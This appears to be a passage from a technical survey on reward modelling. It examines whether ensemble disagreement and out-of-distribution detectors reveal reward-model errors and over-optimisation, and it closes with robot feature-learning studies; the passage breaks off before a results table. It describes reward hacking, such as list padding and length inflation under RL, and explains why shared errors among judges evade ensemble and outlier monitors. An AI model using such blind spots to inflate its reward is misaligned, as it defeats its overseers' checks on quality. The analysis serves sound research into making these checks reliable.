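If ensemble disagreement marks the comparisons that a reward model gets wrong, people should label those comparisons first, a strategy called *active learning*. Gleave and Irving tried it with human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the software drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most, and revealed its label. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

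The selection rule might have been the problem, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a model on the full dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and generated labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and checked how well the members' disagreement on each comparison tracked the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

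The conditions for this test were favourable. The labels depended only on the text, with no hidden context. A neural network had also produced them, so an ensemble of similar networks could probably represent most of what determined them. The correlation could easily be lower if real people gave the labels.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people chose that summary about 80% of the time. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore be reliable overall even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to where it is wrong.

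### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Later studies used ensembles to prevent *over-optimisation*, which happens when a language model's reward keeps rising but the quality of its answers starts to fall. To measure over-optimisation, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

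The experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, for n up to 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

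In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but they prevented it completely only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

This is good evidence that ensembles make a reward model harder to exploit. But the gold standard was also a language model that read the same text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people care about something that no such model detects.

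Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more negative conclusion. On new comparisons of summaries, their largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. During reinforcement learning the models' rankings diverged further, especially when the drift penalty was small. Disagreement therefore increases when a language model moves away from the data that the reward models trained on.

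Ensembles were also more useful when their members were pretrained separately. In a test of best-of-n sampling, reward models selected summaries, and a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original language model. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

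Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that every kind of ensemble missed:

| Task | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | The share containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters shared with the post |
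| Factually consistent summaries of news | Summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers |

The list habit appeared with the full ensemble and with three of its five members. In the other two tasks, the problem affected every member.

A network can easily represent whether an answer contains a list, so these flaws are not clear cases of a missing feature. But the training data didn't show how people would react if half of all answers were lists. The ensemble members could have disagreed about this, but they didn't. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model began producing answers far from those in the training comparisons, and that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

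The problem also affected how quality was measured. A reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble scored the results, and so did another language model that hadn't been trained on that data. The language model's scores revealed more over-optimisation. An evaluator that shares training data with an ensemble can also share its errors.

### Five models that agree on a wrong score

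Suppose five reward models score an answer 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and its true value is 0. The standard deviation of the scores is only 0.16, which suggests little uncertainty. But each score combines a shared error of 2 with an individual error of at most 0.2 in either direction. The standard deviation measures only the individual errors, because the shared error raises every score equally.

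The rules for combining scores don't help either. The mean is 2.0, the variance penalty with λ at 0.5 gives 1.99, and the minimum is 1.8. The general formula of Hahami and colleagues always gives a value between the minimum and the mean, so no choice of c brings the score near 0. The variance penalty would need a λ of 100 to do that, and would then take 20 points off an answer with a variance of just 0.2.

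The general version of this argument comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They consider J judges, which can be reward models or language models that grade answers. In their simplest case, each judge's error is a shared part, s, plus an independent part, u, and

variance of the average error = Var(s) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

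The shared part appears only in the first line. With five judges, if Var(s) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.025, the variance of the average error is about 4 and the expected disagreement is 0.02. If instead Var(s) = 0 and Var(u) = 4, the variance of the average error is 0.8 and the expected disagreement is 3.2. The second group disagrees 160 times as much, but its average is more accurate. The amount of disagreement is therefore not a reliable measure of how wrong the average is.

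They also prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can recover the shared error. The five scores in the example would be the same if the answer were worth 2 and the judges shared no error. To distinguish these cases, an engineer needs evidence of quality from outside the ensemble.

An error that the judges share does more damage as the language model tries more answers, because the model can pick the answer that benefits most from the error. If the judges' average error follows a bell curve with variance v, then the score of the best of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2·v·log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. When v is 1, this limit is 2.6 points for 32 answers and 3.7 points for 1,000. Adding judges lowers v, but not below the variance of the error they share.

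Afrin and Shihab express the overlap among J judges as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which the effective number could not exceed about 1.8 however many judges were added. The real overlap may be smaller, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all the others.

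They avoided this difficulty with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers software can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for about 37%. Panels of five did better than single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of the selected answers less. But using the panel's lowest score, or penalizing disagreement, did not clearly beat using the average score. The small model rarely solved a problem, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

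Most text has no answer key, so Afrin and Shihab tried two outside judges from different model families as substitutes. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Whether the ensemble appeared to be wrong on open-ended prompts would therefore depend on which judge the engineer trusted.

### Larger models may disagree less

Averaging reduces disagreement without correcting a shared error. Suppose a small network's prediction varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 64 such networks varies with a standard deviation of 0.125. If each member of an ensemble is such an average, the members will disagree much less, but any error common to all the networks will be as large as before.

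In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) grouped 24 image classifiers, none trained on photographs of house numbers, into sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles grew larger, they disagreed less with one another about these photographs, and their disagreement became less useful for recognising the photographs as unfamiliar. Kirsch calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*.

Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network may average over many internal parts in much the same way. In an experiment with handwritten digits, ten wide networks disagreed less than ten narrow ones on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Kirsch then selected ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. The result fits the explanation, but Kirsch acknowledges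 that it isn't proof.

How an engineer uses the disagreement also matters. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because disagreement fell on all images but remained higher on the unfamiliar ones. A fixed threshold would still fail, because a level of disagreement that was normal for a small model might never occur in a large one.

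It is unclear whether reward models behave this way. Gleave and Irving found a slightly stronger correlation between disagreement and error in larger models, up to 1.3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences between separately pretrained models persisted from 220 million to three billion parameters. Both results are evidence against a simple collapse at those sizes, but current language models can be far larger.

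### Penalising variance during training

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement to control how far the language model may move from its starting point. They multiply the usual drift penalty by the variance of the ten heads' scores:

objective = score − variance·log(new probability / original probability)

An answer on which the heads disagree therefore has to earn a much higher score before the language model shifts towards it.

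They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this objective and 80 times with the standard one, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The new objective reduced the share of runs that ended up worse than the original model from 29% to 5%. Average quality did not differ significantly (0.34 against 0.31), so the benefit was greater reliability.

The variances of the heads' scores ranged from about 3 to 14 on a standard benchmark, whereas the standard objective, as written in the paper, uses a multiplier of 1. Some of the improvement might therefore come from penalizing all answers more heavily rather than from singling out the doubtful ones.

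The theory behind the method assumes that each score equals the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero, which rules out an error that all the models share. In the example of the five models, the variance is 0.025, so the penalty would be 40 times weaker than in standard training. The language model would move towards the overrated answer faster than if the engineer had ignored uncertainty. The paper also tests scores from large language models, which gave a range for each text. It takes the middle of the range as the true value, which excludes a shared error by definition.

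Ensembles are still common despite these limits. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking in reasoning models, describes them as the standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in deep networks. Its experiments use the same three reward models for both the reward and the uncertainty signal, so an error common to all three would raise the reward without raising the uncertainty.

### Where disagreement does help

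Ensemble disagreement has worked better outside language. Gleave and Irving cite a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, who used a similar ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label for simulated robots and Atari games. This reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Those reward models had no shared pretraining, which may be why their disagreement was more informative.

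Ensemble disagreement works best when the training data doesn't determine how much weight a feature should get. Suppose that in every training comparison the longer answer was also more accurate by the same amount, so we can't tell from the data whether people want length or accuracy. Each reward model gives length a weight of a and accuracy a weight of 1 − a, and every value of a fits the data equally well. If the language model then writes an answer that is 2 units longer than usual and 2 units less accurate, it scores 2a − 2(1 − a) = 4a − 2, so reward models with different values of a give it different scores.

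If the five members have values of a from 0.1 to 0.9 in equal steps, their scores run from −1.6 to 1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.26. This wide spread is a clear warning. But if all five started from the same pretrained model and learned to rely on length, with values of a from 0.88 to 0.92, their scores run from 1.52 to 1.68. The standard deviation is only 0.06, and they all overrate the answer. The data are equally ambiguous in both cases, so whether the ensemble reveals the ambiguity depends only on how diverse its members are.

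### Could a more varied ensemble expose a missing feature?

Ensemble members that all lack a feature may still use different stand-ins for it. If people want real sources, one reward model might reward long reference lists and another might reward well-known authors' names. The two would disagree about an answer that lists many unknown authors. An engineer who looked into such disagreements might discover that sources matter, even though neither model can check them. This depends on the members using different stand-ins, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they often don't, even with different pretraining seeds. Their models also had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and task data.

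A more reliable approach is to give one member information that the others lack, such as the result of looking up each source. Suppose this member scores the overrated answer 0 while the other four still give it 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2. The standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.92. The combined score now depends heavily on the rule used, since the mean is still 1.64 and the variance penalty gives 1.30, but the minimum is 0. But to build such a member, an engineer must already suspect that sources matter, or must add many kinds of information in the hope that one is relevant.

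Disagreement is also harder to interpret when ensemble members are trained on different objectives. If one member learns only about helpfulness and another only about harmlessness, they may disagree because the two aims conflict, rather than because either model lacks something.

Ensemble members from different developers would vary in data, architecture and training. But Afrin and Shihab cite several studies that found correlated errors even across large model families. Their own experiments can't show whether mixing families helps, because both of their two-judge panels came from a single family.

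Human choices can provide the outside evidence that an ensemble needs, but only if the engineer keeps the choices that contradict the ensemble's predictions. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels that most strongly contradicted their ensemble's predictions, which would also erase the evidence of a missing feature.

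## Does out-of-distribution detection find feedback a reward model cannot explain?

A reward model gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything it trained on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested out-of-distribution detection as a fallback for this problem, so that the system can leave unfamiliar cases to a person. Such a detector examines only the input, which for a language reward model means the prompt and the answers. The robot's test instead examined how well the person's response fitted the robot's goals. As with the push that righted the mug, feedback can be unexplained although the input is familiar, and the reverse is possible too:

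| | Explained choice | Unexplained choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A user asks for a summary of a news story. People choose the accurate summary, as the reward model predicts. | A user asks for a reading list on a common topic. People reject the clearer answer because two of its books don't exist, and the reward model's scores don't depend on whether books exist. |
| Unfamiliar input | The request for a summary arrives in a language missing from the training data. People choose the accurate summary, as predicted. | A user asks for a knitting pattern in a rare notation. People reject the neater answer because the garment wouldn't fit, which the reward model can't work out. |

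A detector of unfamiliar inputs can at best separate the top row from the bottom row, but finding a missing feature requires separating the columns. The reading list is the hardest case for such a detector because the prompt and both answers look ordinary, and only the criterion people used to compare the answers is new to the reward model.

### Distance from familiar answers

Many detectors use the numbers inside the network. Let h be the list of internal numbers for an answer, μ the average of h over a set of familiar answers, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of an answer is

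D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Suppose there are two internal numbers, one for length and one for detail. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so longer answers usually contain more detail. A long, detailed answer at (2, 2) and a long, vague one at (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the detailed answer and 6.3 for the vague one, because long, vague answers are rare. If the familiar answers follow a bell curve, about 11% of them are at least as far out as the detailed answer, and only about two in a billion are at least as far out as the vague one.

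*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors in reinforcement learning, lists two weaknesses of this distance. It is sensitive to errors in Σ, and it assumes that the familiar data form a roughly elliptical cloud. The first matters for language models because Σ is so large. For the 2,048 internal numbers in the reward model of Banerjee and colleagues, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

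A better estimate of Σ would not help with the reading list, because the distance formula doesn't include people's choices. If the long, detailed answer is the one with the invented books, its distance is 2.1 whether people choose it or reject it.

### Energy and confidence

Developers don't always have access to a reward model's internal numbers or its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore tested a detector that needs only the final scores of the two answers, A and B:

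energy = −log( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) )

A pair of answers with higher energy counts as less familiar. The formula comes from image classification, where a network's output for a class rises as an image looks more like the training examples of that class. A reward model's output is supposed to rise with the quality of the answer, so the formula is less justified here. If two answers score 2 and 1, the energy is −2.3. If they score −2 and −3, it is 1.7, so the second pair counts as less familiar even though the model predicts the same 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer in both. The second pair might just be two bad answers to an ordinary question. Its answers might also be no worse than those in the first pair, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the general level of the scores for a prompt.

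A simpler detector uses the model's *confidence*, in this case the larger of the two predicted probabilities, and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty about the right label differs from unfamiliarity. For example, two equally good summaries of an ordinary post would give a confidence of 50%, the lowest possible. Confidence did worse than energy in the tests by LeVine and colleagues.

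They used a public reward model trained on human choices between English summaries. To create unfamiliar inputs, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a translated comparison gets a higher energy than an English one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how many translated comparisons the detector misses when its threshold is set, as is usual, to let 95% of the English ones pass.

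| Translated part | Accuracy of the reward model | AUROC of the detector | Translated comparisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | – |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The detector responds more to the changes that reduce accuracy most, but it misses most of the translated comparisons in every case. A switch from English to French is also much easier to notice than an invented book title.

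In a second test, they inserted, deleted or replaced random words. Detection improved as they changed more words, and the translations behaved much like texts with about 15% of their words changed. The reward model was most overconfident when the summaries contained only a little noise, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With a lot of noise, its confidence fell too, and its probabilities became better calibrated than on the original English.

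Both tests changed the texts and kept the original human labels, so they varied how familiar the input was but not the criterion people used to judge it. They are evidence only about the rows of the first table. Swapping the labels of all the comparisons would change the accuracy but leave every energy score the same.

### Outliers during reinforcement learning

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, use unfamiliarity to detect over-optimisation. They first train the reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which maximises

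I(S; Y) − c·I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, Y is the human choice, and S is a compressed representation from which the model computes its score. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours representations that predict the choice. The second penalises keeping details of the text that don't help predict it, and c sets the size of this penalty. In practice, training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of S close to a standard bell curve.

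The software then compares answers from before and after reinforcement learning in this compressed space. It groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer, multiplies this distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 90 new answers form a cluster 0.5 away from the old ones and 10 form a cluster 6 away, the total is 45 + 60 = 105. Miao and colleagues call this the *Cluster Separation Index*. When they trained a language model with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM instead, it remained much lower.

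A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance from the old answers. It flags a new answer if fewer than 1% of old answers would be expected to be that far away, and tracks the proportion flagged. Across four language models of seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as over-optimised consistently had much larger distances than other new answers. During training with a standard reward model, the flagged proportion started low and later rose sharply.

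The distance also worked as a penalty during training, replacing the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with the new penalty for 57% of helpfulness prompts, and those of the model trained with the usual one for 13%. The difference was much smaller for harmlessness prompts (30% against 24%).

These results are a good reason to monitor outliers during reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about missing features, because GPT-4 judged which answers were over-optimised using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, missing the point, and wordy or repetitive text. If GPT-4 overlooked a flaw that is not on the list, such as an invented book, the answer would count as normal and a small distance would look like a correct result.

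The detector could still react to the side effects of a missing feature. A language model that learned to invent books might recommend far more books, which would make its answers outliers. But the same could happen if it began to recommend more real books. The method measures how far the answers have moved from the original language model's, so someone still has to judge whether the change was good.

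It also depends on the bottleneck. Miao and colleagues found that in a standard reward model without one, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate over-optimisation. According to the 2024 paper, monitoring also involves some delay, because the software has to generate and process answers to a set of test prompts.

### What the representation leaves out

A bottleneck makes some outliers easier to find but can hide others. If an aspect of the text doesn't help predict the choices in the training data, the penalty encourages the network to discard it. Two texts that differ only in that aspect then have the same internal numbers, so they are equally far from the familiar answers. Researchers call this *feature collapse*, and according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), it makes detection from a network's high-level representations impossible.

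Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an image classifier trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so the Mahalanobis distance distinguished photographs of dogs from those of the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also estimated the best result any detector could achieve with a given network's internal numbers by training a linear classifier on those numbers for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar images, yet even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets. In another test, they kept only the directions in the representation that best distinguished one unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection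 worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what is missing can't choose the right ones.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Domain Feature Collapse* for networks trained on a single kind of data, such as medical images. If the network compresses its input as far as the task allows, it keeps no information about what kind of image it has received, because this never varied during training. Real networks compress less than the proof assumes, but the effect can still be large. At a threshold that accepts 95% of medical images as familiar, networks trained on medical images also accept 53% of handwritten digits.

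By the same reasoning, tracking the language of a text doesn't help a reward model trained only on English comparisons. LeVine and colleagues instead suspect that they got their results because pretraining on many languages led the network to represent a translation much like the English original. Either effect would make French text hard to detect.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a second network that has had only general pretraining. An image must first be close enough to the training images in the second network's representation. The usual detector then examines it in the first network's representation. Used alone, the pretrained network missed only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images that showed a new class from the same domain. A reading list with invented books is more like the second case, since its topic, style and format are all familiar.

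Engineers can also constrain training so that the network retains more of its input. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that one such constraint reduces feature collapse and can improve detection on simple image tasks. On more complex tasks, the improvement was not significant and the constraint made the network generalise worse, possibly because the extra features introduced spurious correlations.

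Even if a reward model's internal representation recorded whether a book exists, the detector would flag neither real nor invented books if the training data contained both, because both would be familiar. The test must therefore also use what people chose, even when the representation is complete.

### When an outlier does mean that the model is wrong

The best evidence for the method comes from *simulation-based inference*, in which scientists write a simulator of some process, run it with many parameter settings, and train a neural network to infer the parameters from the simulated data. If the simulator is wrong, the network still produces an answer for real data, often a plausible one.

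To detect this, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues add a second network that reduces each dataset to a short list of summary numbers (*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, 2024). They train it so that the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve. They measure how far the summaries of real data are from this curve using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are the same. To set the threshold for an alarm, they run repeated simulations to see how large the distance gets by chance.

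Schmitt and colleagues ran one test on a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. They generated data from three altered versions, each with one part removed, and checked whether the summaries revealed the change. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected the change from a single time series 99.8% of the time when the missing part was the effect of government interventions, 78.9% when it was case reporting, and 63.1% when it was a group of carriers. With five time series, it detected all three changes almost every time. The real German data did not trigger an alarm.

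Another test is closer to preference learning, because the data are human decisions. The simulator models how long people take to choose between two options. When 10% of the responses were fast guesses, which the simulator doesn't include, the discrepancy rose from 0.45 to 2.68, and the error in the inferred parameters rose from 0.25 to 2.66. Slow responses from people whose minds had wandered raised both by less, to 1.18 and 0.55. In this test, the discrepancy was a useful guide to the size of the error.

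An outlier is informative in these tests because the data include the behaviour the model is supposed to explain, and the simulator defines what that behaviour should look like. For a reward model, that behaviour is the human's choice, which the detectors leave out of their data.

Even so, the method has two weaknesses that would carry over to preferences. In the simplest experiment, the task was to infer two averages. Two summary numbers were enough for this, but with them the test detected errors only in the assumed range of the averages, not in the assumed noise. With four, it detected both, but the estimates were less accurate when the assumed noise was wrong. A representation can therefore contain everything the task requires but too little information to detect some wrong assumptions.

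The alarm also doesn't distinguish data the simulator can't reproduce from data that is only unfamiliar. In the same experiment, it went off when the true averages were unusual, even though the simulator could reproduce the data with the right parameters.

### A counterpart for preferences

A reward model combined with the Bradley–Terry formula can also simulate choices, but not the prompts that users will send. An engineer could simulate labels for real prompts and answers, then compare the resulting combinations of prompt, answers and label with the real ones. Since the prompts and answers are the same in both sets, an unfamiliar prompt can't cause a difference by itself. This would be a posterior predictive check in which a network, instead of the engineer, determines how to sort the comparisons. Neither LeVine and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues score the label together with the text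 in this way. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a detector with a similar logic for reinforcement learning, which predicts what will follow an action and measures the error.

The engineer could learn little from a single comparison. If the model gives A a 90% chance and the person picks B, the choice is surprising, but the person would pick B in a tenth of such comparisons even if the model were correct. The robot could learn more from one push because it could measure the wasted effort. A test for preferences needs a batch of comparisons, and its result depends on the summary numbers, as it did for Schmitt and colleagues.

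Suppose that after a reward model is trained, annotators start checking whether recommended books exist. In each of 100 new comparisons, the model predicts a 75% chance that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer. They choose it 75 times, so a summary that records only overall agreement shows nothing wrong. But they choose it 27 times in the 50 comparisons where the higher-scoring answer recommends books, and 48 times in the other 50. The model predicts about 37.5 for each group, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so a summary with a separate number for each group would reveal a discrepancy of 3.4 standard deviations in both.

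It is difficult to obtain a summary that makes this distinction. If engineers trained it only to infer the reward model's parameters, nothing in the training would make it keep an aspect of the text that the reward ignores. The internal representations of a separate pretrained language model might work better, for the same reason that a second network helped with images. In this example, they would only need to record whether an answer recommends books, not whether each book exists, which may be impossible to tell from the text alone. The engineer could then read the comparisons in that group, or ask the annotators about them, and find out that people had been looking up the titles.

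## Can an explicit set of features be kept beside a neural reward model?

With a list of named features, an engineer can add "the recommended books exist", and the learner has one more weight to estimate. The engineer can't add a feature directly to a neural reward model, and can only collect more comparisons and hope that the network learns it from them.

A short list of features also keeps misfits visible. By Cover's count, a learner with three features can fit 3.3% of the possible patterns of answers to 12 comparisons. A fourth feature raises this to 11.3%, so random answers would still usually produce a misfit. The new feature can be a neural network, as long as it is trained on other data and stays fixed while the learner fits the comparisons. If the network changes to fit them too, the count no longer applies, and the network can fit answers that would otherwise have been misfits.

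### Teaching a robot the feature it lacks

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, apply this idea to a robot arm whose features don't cover a laptop on the table below it. When the arm carries a cup over the laptop, a person pushes the arm away, and the software estimates β from the push. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

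The person does this with *feature traces*. She places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions. The software assumes that the feature's value, φ, falls along each trace, and trains a small network (two layers of 64 units) to reproduce this order:

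P(position s has the higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a feature in place of the reward. The software also treats all traces' starting points as tied with each other, and does the same for their end points, so that the feature's values are comparable between traces. Even ten traces of 39 positions each, the average length in the experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

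The software then adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the push that it couldn't explain, and updates the weights.

The researchers compared learning from traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), in which a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks, they gave both methods two known features and withheld a third that mattered. The deep IRL network was larger, with two layers of 128 units, and its demonstrations contained more positions than the traces did. The reward learned from traces was still closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). It improved steadily with more traces, but the deep IRL reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

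The movements the robot planned with the learned rewards were also better, but by less (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001). By the conversion used earlier for the robot's pushes, the method accounts for about 36% of the otherwise unexplained variation in reward error, but only about 2% in movement quality.

An expert had provided these traces. Twelve people new to the method, all with a technical background, then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on them still beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

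These experiments measure how well the robot learns a feature after asking for one, but not whether it asks at the right time. Bobu and colleagues take the detection step from the earlier work on β and assume that it works. To see why its accuracy matters, suppose that 10 of 100 pushes concern a missing feature, and that β falls below the threshold for 80% of these but also for 20% of the others (invented figures). The robot would then ask for a new feature 26 times, and 18 of the requests would be unnecessary. Each unnecessary request might require ten traces from the person and add a near-copy of a feature the robot already has.

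The method also needs a person who knows what the robot is missing and can demonstrate it. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and they note that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Spurious correlations made it surprisingly difficult to train on both positions and orientations, so the researchers trained each network on only one. The engineers therefore had to know whether the missing feature concerned the cup's position or its tilt.

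The 2022 journal version by Bobu and colleagues includes a variant without detection, in which the person teaches every feature before giving any demonstrations. This variant beat deep IRL most of the time, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. It depends on the person thinking of every relevant feature in advance, which the researchers acknowledge often won't happen.

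### Features on the list that people taught poorly

A feature can be on the list and still have the wrong weight. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The varying distance may mean that she doesn't care about the laptop, or that she couldn't attend to everything at once.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β:

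P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

Here θ is positive for features that the person wants more of. If β is zero for the laptop, its weight θ does not affect the probability of any movement, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight and the feature is underspecified.

To find such features, the software measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it in a narrow range. Normal variation differs between features, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and demonstrators who ignore it. If the observed variation in laptop distance is six times as probable for demonstrators who ignore the laptop as for those who attend to it, and the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the feature is underspecified is 86%. The robot then reports its uncertainty about the distance to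 the laptop and requests demonstrations that take that distance into account.

Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes those a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. In simulations with four relevant features and four distractors, such as the distance to a fork, targeted requests matched or beat requests about random features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm after one of three introductions: no guidance, a demonstration of what the robot had learned so far, or a sentence naming the underspecified feature. The sentence always named the right feature, so this study didn't test the diagnosis. The learned reward improved by 0.021 with the sentence and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 without it, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards in the test set.

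Most of this difference came from how the software used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the software could assume that people had attended to that feature and weight their new demonstrations to match. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the sentence. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Better evidence for named features is that people who had only watched the robot move often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

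In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements instead of demonstrating again. Starting from the same diagnosis, it keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the underspecified ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It then picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the underspecified features, so the two movements usually differ in those.

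In simulations across 20 settings, the learned reward was on average 13.0% better after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten, than with a standard method that used the demonstrations unchanged. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting with two underspecified features. Errors in the diagnosis reduce the benefit. If the software wrongly classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a correct weight and has to relearn it from the answers. In a study with 12 people, adjusting the starting point and naming the feature both significantly improved the result, but the researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis.

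Both papers assume a linear reward and a candidate list that contains every relevant feature, so their methods can find poorly taught features but not missing ones. A missing feature could also cause a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a person steers the cup around a sleeping cat that isn't on the list, and the cat lies somewhere else in each demonstration. The detours would make the cup's distance from the laptop vary widely, so the robot would ask about the laptop.

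### Letting a language model propose the feature

A language model can suggest a feature that the reward is missing. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that plans the best movement under the current reward and gives it to GPT-4o together with the person's demonstration. GPT-4o names the one feature that best explains the difference and writes code to compute it. ALGAE adds the feature, learns new weights from the demonstrations, and repeats the process if the robot's movement is still wrong.

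The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with one missing feature at a time. The table shows how good the robot's movements were after the relevant objects had moved, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). In the "all at once" method, GPT-4o lists features from the task description without seeing what the robot got wrong.

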